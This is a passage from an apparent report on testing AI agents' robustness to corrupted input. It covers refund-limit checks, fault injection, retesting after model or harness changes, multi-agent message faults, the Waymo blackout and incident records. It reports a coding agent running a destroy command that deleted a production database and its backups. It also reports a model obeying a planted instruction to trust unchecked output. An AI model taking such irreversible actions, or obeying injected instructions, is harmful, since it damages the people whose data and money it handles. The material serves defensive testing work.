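The guarantee is poorly suited to an agent's input, and faster computers wouldn't change that. It requires the output to stay the same when the input changes slightly, but 12.50 and 1250 differ by a single character, and the agent should treat them differently. Much garbage differs from correct input by more than a slight change, such as an outdated returns policy that shares few sentences with the current one. The certificate also covers one output at a time, whereas each of an agent's actions affects what it reads next. Finally, a network can meet the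 condition and still be wrong, for example by approving every refund.

### How much a limited guarantee is worth

Formal methods arguably work best on the easiest part of the problem. False data that is well formed will pass a formal check unless the check has a more reliable source to compare it with. Many harms are also hard to write down as rules. For example, nobody can write a short formula that separates a fair summary of a customer's complaint from a misleading one. Bloomfield and Rushby favour external checks but concede that correct behaviour is not easy to specify or check for general-purpose agents. Sankar and colleagues formalized only the parts of each policy that can be enforced by checking tool calls, so their checks don't cover what the agent says.

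The objection is right about the limits of proof, but a proved bound on the worst outcome still reduces what testing has to show. With the refund limit in place, the supplier can test the three assumptions instead of running trials to show that large overpayments are rare. It can then use most of its trials to check for false messages, wrong orders and undeserved refunds. None of these can cost the shop more in refunds on one order than the customer paid.

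Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the agent requests an overpayment in 1 per cent of cases with a wrong price. An engineer who has read the proof and traced the records puts the probability that the check has any flaw at 1 per cent. The chance of an overpayment in such a case is then at most

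0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The engineer can multiply these numbers without showing that the agent and the check fail independently, which would be necessary if both numbers were failure rates. The second number is the probability that the check has any flaw, which doesn't depend on which order comes in. The bound holds even if a flawed check fails every time the agent does.

Testing alone would take about 30,000 clean trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, whereas 299 are enough to support the agent's 1 per cent. The weak point is the engineer's 1 per cent, which is judged rather than measured. It has to cover every way the assumptions could fail, including a shared record. It is plausible only for something as simple as the refund limit, because a checker with hundreds of rules would be much harder to call perfect.

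### Testing the checks

Checks need testing as much as the agent does, because a faulty one can let harm through or block legitimate work. The risk grows when language models write the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used a language model to translate agents' instructions into Cedar, and the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. But wider coverage doesn't make each rule correct. When a model drafted rules for NOMOS, simple software checks found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules. One retail rule blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded.

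Other errors appear only when a rule is applied to real cases. The trial rule in the table came from a telecom policy that told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The rule reversed this and blocked payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a similar precaution, a log-only mode that records what a rule would have decided without blocking anything.

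Replays of ordinary conversations rarely show what happens when the check's data is wrong or missing, so testers also have to inject faults into the check. Five tests would cover the main assumptions behind the refund limit.

| Injected fault | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| The price in the order database changes to 1250 | The limit for order 4417 stays at €12.50 |
| The payment record doesn't respond | The service pays nothing and alerts staff |
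| Two requests for €12.50 arrive at the same moment | The service pays one of them |
| The service crashes after paying but before it records the refund | After the restart, it finds the payment before it accepts another request |
| A tester turns the check off and requests €1,250 in a copy of the system | The copy pays, which shows that the check was what stopped the payment |

The tester should send these requests straight to the payment service, since a careful agent might never ask for €1,250.

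## Whether the evidence holds for the system in use

Trials, logs and proofs all describe the system as it was when somebody examined it, and the deployed system can easily differ from that one. For example, if a supplier tests a payment check in October and replaces the payment service in November, the test results describe a check that is no longer in use.

### What changes after a test

| What changes | Example | Evidence it voids | Evidence that survives |
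|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider updates the model behind the same name | All trials of the agent's behaviour | The proof and tests of the refund limit |
| Prompt | A new sentence tells the agent to settle cases faster | All trials of the agent's behaviour | The proof and tests of the refund limit |
| Harness | An update shortens long conversations earlier | Trials of the agent and of retries | The proof, if every payment still passes through the check |
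| Tool schemas | The order service starts to report prices in cents | Trials and checks that use the price | Trials of requests that need no price |
| Memory | The agent saves notes on past customers | Trials that began with an empty memory | Tests of the payment service |
| Permissions | The shop removes a €100 limit on refunds | The bound on the loss from one refund | The rate of wrong requests, if the model never saw the limit |
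| Traffic | Orders double before Christmas | The operating rate and the limit on waiting times | Harm rates for each kind of input, if the cases stay similar |

A result still applies after a change if nothing it depends on has changed. For example, the proof of the refund limit still applies when the model is replaced, but the results of the 300 trials with wrong prices don't, because they depend on the model's choices and on everything it read before making them.

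Memory and traffic are hard to test for because they change without a new release. An agent that passed its tests with no saved notes may have thousands months later, including wrong ones. The supplier can test with a copy of the memory from live use, but that copy also goes out of date.

### The same error in a different place

A harness update might change where an error message appears in the conversation, even if the model, the instructions and the tools stay the same. Most harnesses leave the message in the tool's result. A harness could also repeat it in a new message with the user role, add a sentence of advice, or delete the failed call from the history. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested these choices on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

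In the first experiments, five of six models seldom retried after a temporary error that appeared only in the tool's result. They retried at most 37 per cent of the time, and one model never retried. When a note restated the error outside the tool's result, the same five models nearly always took the right next step.

The note could also make a model less likely to stop after an error that no retry could fix. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95 per cent of cases with the usual layout, but in only 2 per cent when the note replaced the failed call, even though the note said that retrying wouldn't help. When the harness kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. If a supplier tested one of these layouts and shipped another, its test results could show the opposite of how its agent behaves. Stronger wording didn't solve the problem. With the failed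 call deleted, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B called a tool again in all 60 trials, even when the note said "Do not call any tool again".

The researchers then built the layout with the new message into the software that runs the model, and compared results with it on and off. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, it raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On Kraishan's benchmark, which also includes silent corruption, it made no measurable difference, even on explicit errors. That benchmark scores the final state after several turns, and one better decision may not be enough to change it. The software also reacts only to results it recognizes as errors, so it could not respond to a price of 1250.

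The 14.2 points don't measure the effect of placement alone, because the software both moved the error and added advice. It gave the right advice for 29.8 per cent of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9 per cent and none for the rest. Wrong advice could be expensive for a refund agent, since a note that a retry should succeed could lead it to pay twice. Woo and colleagues would limit such advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

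Changing the software that runs the model can have an even larger effect. Llama-3.3-70B passed 82 per cent of fault-free ToolMaze runs on the researchers' own software but 24 per cent on llama.cpp, a widely used alternative. The two setups used different compressed versions of the model and handled its tool calls differently, so the model's name alone was not enough to identify the system tested.

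A result for a model in one harness may therefore not hold in another, which is consistent with the differences between harnesses in the MCP-Injector experiment. The strongest commercial models may be less sensitive to layout, but these experiments didn't include them, so a supplier would have to test its own agent to find out.

### A retesting rule for the refund agent

The claim about release 3.2 ends with any change, but the supplier doesn't have to repeat all the work behind it. A reasonable rule has five parts:

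1. **After a harness update,** feed stored conversations through the old and new versions and compare the prompts they produce. If the prompts are identical, byte for byte, and the code that handles the model's replies hasn't changed, keep the trial results.
2. **If the model or anything it reads has changed,** run 299 fresh orders with wrong prices, none of which may end in an excluded outcome. Repeat the tests for every other kind of input that the supplier makes a claim about.
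3. **If the payment service or its records have changed,** repeat the five fault tests of the refund limit and check the proof's assumptions again.
4. **If permissions or traffic have changed,** recalculate the largest possible loss, the share of each kind of input, and the number of held cases that staff can handle.
5. **If nothing seems to have changed,** run 20 orders with wrong prices every day anyway, in case the provider has updated the model without notice.

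The first part relies on the fact that a model can react only to the input it receives. Woo and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their software did not change conversations that had no errors.

The daily test can catch large changes but not small ones. If an update raised the overpayment rate to 10 per cent, 20 trials would have an 88 per cent chance of revealing it on the first day. An agent whose rate stayed at 1 per cent would still fail the test on about 18 per cent of days, so one failure should lead to a larger test before anyone switches the agent off.

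Frequent releases make the rule burdensome. If a supplier changes the prompt every week, even an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail the 299-order test about once a month, and the supplier might be tempted to rerun the test until the agent passes. The supplier would do better to release less often and use a larger test.

### Faults between agents

Many systems divide work among several agents, which adds messages that can go wrong on the way. *When Messages Go Wrong*, from October 2026, covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including web navigation, office work and repairs to software. The researchers interfered only with messages between agents. They lost some, delayed others, and replaced or removed part of the content of the rest. They compared three arrangements:

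- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, whose findings go to a verifier and then to an agent that decides.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs the worker, receives the findings, and decides.
- **Flat:** the sequential chain, plus a direct route from the worker to the deciding agent.

With faults, the flat arrangement completed 53.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for the sequential one and 3.2 per cent for the hierarchical one. The flat arrangement did better because it has a second route, so the deciding agent still has the worker's findings if the message to the verifier goes missing.

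These percentages depend heavily on where the faults occurred. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the worker's handoff of its findings, where the flat arrangement has a spare route. When a fault affected an earlier message, the arrangements differed by less than 0.7 points, because both routes then carried its effects. The 53 per cent is therefore good evidence for having a second route at a vulnerable point, but not for flat arrangements in general.

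Of the 8,335 failed runs with full detection records, 20.7 per cent continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2 per cent when part of a message was missing, and zero when the handoff never arrived or missed its deadline. An agent keeps waiting if no message arrives, but it can mistake a partial message for a complete one. Some of these failures are less serious than they sound, because certain tasks required supporting evidence as well as a correct answer. In one example, the answer was right but the run failed because three evidence fields had been lost.

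The spare route removed mostly visible failures. In a matched set of runs, silent failures fell only from 17.6 per cent of runs in the sequential arrangement to 16.6 per cent in the flat one, where they made up about half of the remaining failures. An organisation that added a spare route and saw its overall failure rate fall could easily overlook how little the silent failures had changed.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, also found that the arrangement of agents affects how well a system copes with faults. They injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems and measured what share of previously solved tasks each system could still solve. When the fault was an unworkable plan, MetaGPT, in which each agent passes its work to the next, still solved 44 to 56 per cent of those tasks. Table-Critic, in which one agent checks another's work and sends it back, still solved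 more than 89 per cent. MetaGPT wrote code and Table-Critic answered questions about tables, so the arrangement may not explain the whole difference.

Communication faults had little effect in *MAS-FIRE*, where MetaGPT kept over 93 per cent of its successes. Jia and colleagues duplicated, looped or misdirected messages but left their content unchanged. The result doesn't contradict the October study, because ordinary software can discard a duplicate message but can't restore a missing paragraph.

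*MAS-FIRE* also shows how upgrading a model can make a system worse. The researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust another agent's output without checking it, then put errors into that output. The system kept 70.6 per cent of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3 per cent with GPT-5, the stronger model, which followed the bad instruction more strictly. Similarly, a refund agent's prompt might contain a line such as "the order service is always right", which could do little harm for a year and then cost the shop money after a model upgrade.

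### Why separate tests miss combined faults

Suppose the shop uses one agent to investigate refunds and another to pay them. In its test, the first agent receives the price 1250, opens the payment record and writes, "Order 4417, listed price 1250. The customer paid 12.50, so check the amount." The second agent receives this note in its own test and holds the refund. Both agents pass. In operation, the software between them cuts every note after the first sentence, and the second agent pays €1,250. Neither test could have revealed this, because neither included that software. The shop has to test the agents and the software together, and deliberately damage the notes as they pass between the agents.

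Testing every combination of faults isn't feasible. The refund agent's grid has 96 single faults, which form 4,560 pairs. At 299 trials each, the pairs would need almost 1.4 million trials. Most pairs would reveal little, so the tester should start with those in which the second fault disables whatever catches the first, such as a wrong price together with an unavailable payment record.

*When Messages Go Wrong* contains a small experiment of this kind. It tested a protection that re-sent missing messages, ignored duplicates, and obtained fresh evidence when something looked incomplete or inconsistent. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded without the protection and with it.

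| What the corruption reached | Sequential, without → with protection | Flat, without → with protection |
|---|---|---|
| The first handoff | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| The first handoff and the recovery messages | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every route for the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The rows after the first show that the protection works only while some route to the evidence remains intact. A test limited to the first row would miss this and give the protection a perfect score.

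Whether a pair of faults is worth testing depends on how often the two occur together. If 0.4 per cent of requests have a wrong price, and the payment record is independently unavailable for 0.3 per cent, a shop with 1,000 requests a day will see both together about once in 83 days. But a single faulty update could affect both systems, and every request would then have both faults until someone fixed the update. Testers should therefore look first for faults with a common cause.

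### Gathering evidence in operation

Live operation includes faults and combinations that nobody thought to test. The supplier can start learning from it before a new version handles any money.

Replaying recorded traffic takes the fewest resources of any method. The tester gives the new version a past conversation, perhaps with a fault added, and observes its next step. Woo and colleagues did this at 30 points in six recorded coding sessions. When the layout kept the failed call, one model chose the right action in 55.6 per cent of cases and another in 57.8 per cent. In short invented scenarios, most models had chosen correctly almost every time once a note restated the error. The two tests did not use all the same models, but the gap suggests that invented cases can be too easy.

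A replay can't continue from the recording alone when the new version does something the old one didn't. If the new version opens a payment record that the old one never opened, the recording contains no reply, so the tester has to supply a simulated record or end the run there. The replay must also have no connection to the real payment system, and the tester should remove personal details that don't affect the test.

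In *shadow running*, the new version receives a copy of each live request while the old version still serves the customer. The harness has to block every action by the new version that would change a record or send a message, and someone should check that its extra lookups don't slow down the order service. Shadow running works well for collecting evidence on ordinary requests, since the shop would have 30,000 in about a month. It is slow for garbage, since 299 wrong prices would take 75 days to arrive. It also can't show how customers would respond to the new version, because they are replying to the old one.

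A *gradual release* gives the new version a small share of real requests, such as 1 per cent, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. The shop should assign requests at random, since giving the new version only simple ones would make it look better than it is. It should decide in advance which results will stop the release, and make sure it can return to the old version within minutes. It should also set a daily limit on refunds, because returning to the old version doesn't recover money already paid.

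A first week without incidents is weak evidence that a new version is safe. At 1 per cent of traffic, the version handles about 70 requests in a week, and there is a 76 per cent chance that none has a wrong price. Evidence builds up slowly even in full operation. A shop that releases a new version every month sees about 120 wrong prices per version. If the version handles all of them safely, the upper bound on its harm rate is still 2.5 per cent.

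The shop can speed this up by injecting faults into the live system, a practice called *chaos engineering*. A test copy may lack the real system's old records, delays and competing requests. To limit the risk, staff could buy 20 phone cases with the shop's own card, so that any overpayment returns to the shop, then corrupt the prices of those orders and ask the agent for refunds. The software that injects the faults should be blocked from changing any other order and should restore the prices automatically. A named person should watch the test and be able to stop it. The shop should run this test only after the same faults have caused no harm in a copy.

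These methods may not show what happens when a fault affects everyone. If the new version holds a tenth of its requests for staff to check, a 1 per cent release produces one held case a day. A full release produces 100 a day, but staff can check only 50.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its driverless taxis for dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests for confirmation surged, the remote staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

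In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that the first traffic lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above the usual volume, and at about 5.55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark lights, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself.

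The city's account is harsher. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reports 63 manual retrievals and an ambulance that Waymo cars delayed by 40 minutes. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts each stop as a separate vehicle. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency workers once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

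These cars faced a familiar kind of garbage input, a missing value, though they are not language-model agents. Each car's response was cautious and would have been safe on an ordinary day. The trouble came from the queue they shared. Suppose remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour. If 200 arrive each hour, almost every car gets a quick reply, but if 400 arrive, the backlog grows by 100 an hour, and after two hours a new request waits 40 minutes.

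Tests with one car at one dark junction would have missed this. Waymo acknowledges that its confirmation procedure dated from early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, so the company had evidence, but for a smaller system. Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the 1997 tests of operating systems, described the event to Fortune (2025) as an "operational management failure", apparently not a fault in the cars' software. He argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that such a fleet could cope with an earthquake. That proof would need to include the number of remote workers per car, which Waymo declined to give at the city's hearing.

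Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reported a company director's statement that cars no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights during such an outage. This shortens the queue by removing a check, so the company also needs evidence that the cars cross safely without it. ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that Waymo cars were again part of a traffic jam in July 2026, during Independence Day celebrations. The circumstances were different, so the jam is little evidence of whether the blackout fix works, but it suggests that evidence about one kind of citywide disruption may not apply to another.

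The refund agent needs the same kind of test. If a software update corrupts every price and the agent correctly holds all 1,000 of a day's requests, the staff will need 20 days to check them. A tester can detect this backlog by sending a full day's requests with wrong prices through a copy of the system and limiting how many held cases anyone resolves.

### Incidents and near misses

Reports of agent accidents are common, but few establish that bad input was the trigger. One that does is *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a first-hand account by alexeyondata. In February 2026, the owner of an online course platform was using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that manages cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a state file. That file was still on an old computer, so Terraform treated the infrastructure as nonexistent and began to create duplicates. The owner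 noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to remove the duplicates.

The owner then gave the agent an archive from the old computer. Unpacking it replaced the current state file with one that listed the real platform. The agent then ran Terraform's command to destroy everything in that file. This deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon's cloud division restored the data about 24 hours later from a copy that the owner couldn't see.

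The missing file started the chain of events, and the replaced file made the last command destructive. But the owner accepts the blame because they overruled the agent's advice to keep two projects separate and then let the command run. The platform now restores a backup every night and queries it to confirm that it works, which in effect retests one safeguard.

In another case, Amazon says one of several recent problems in its online store arose when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company calls the cause unrelated to AI and blames systems that let one person's mistake spread too far. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, until someone deleted the reference. The accounts differ on how much AI contributed overall,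 but Amazon itself acknowledges the outdated wiki.

Incidents like these are useful as ideas for tests, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar runs ended well and many failures never become public. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of "harms or near harms", has the same limitation.

A shop can learn more from its own near misses, because it can work out what share of its requests they make up. If the refund limit blocks a request for €1,250, nobody loses money, but the agent has made the mistake. With four wrong prices a day and an error rate of 1 per cent, the shop would record about 15 blocked overpayments a year and no actual ones. Staff should also review a random sample of uneventful runs, because a near miss that triggers no check looks like a success. They need to be able to report their own mistakes without punishment,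 or the record will be incomplete. Each near miss can become a test case for the next release.
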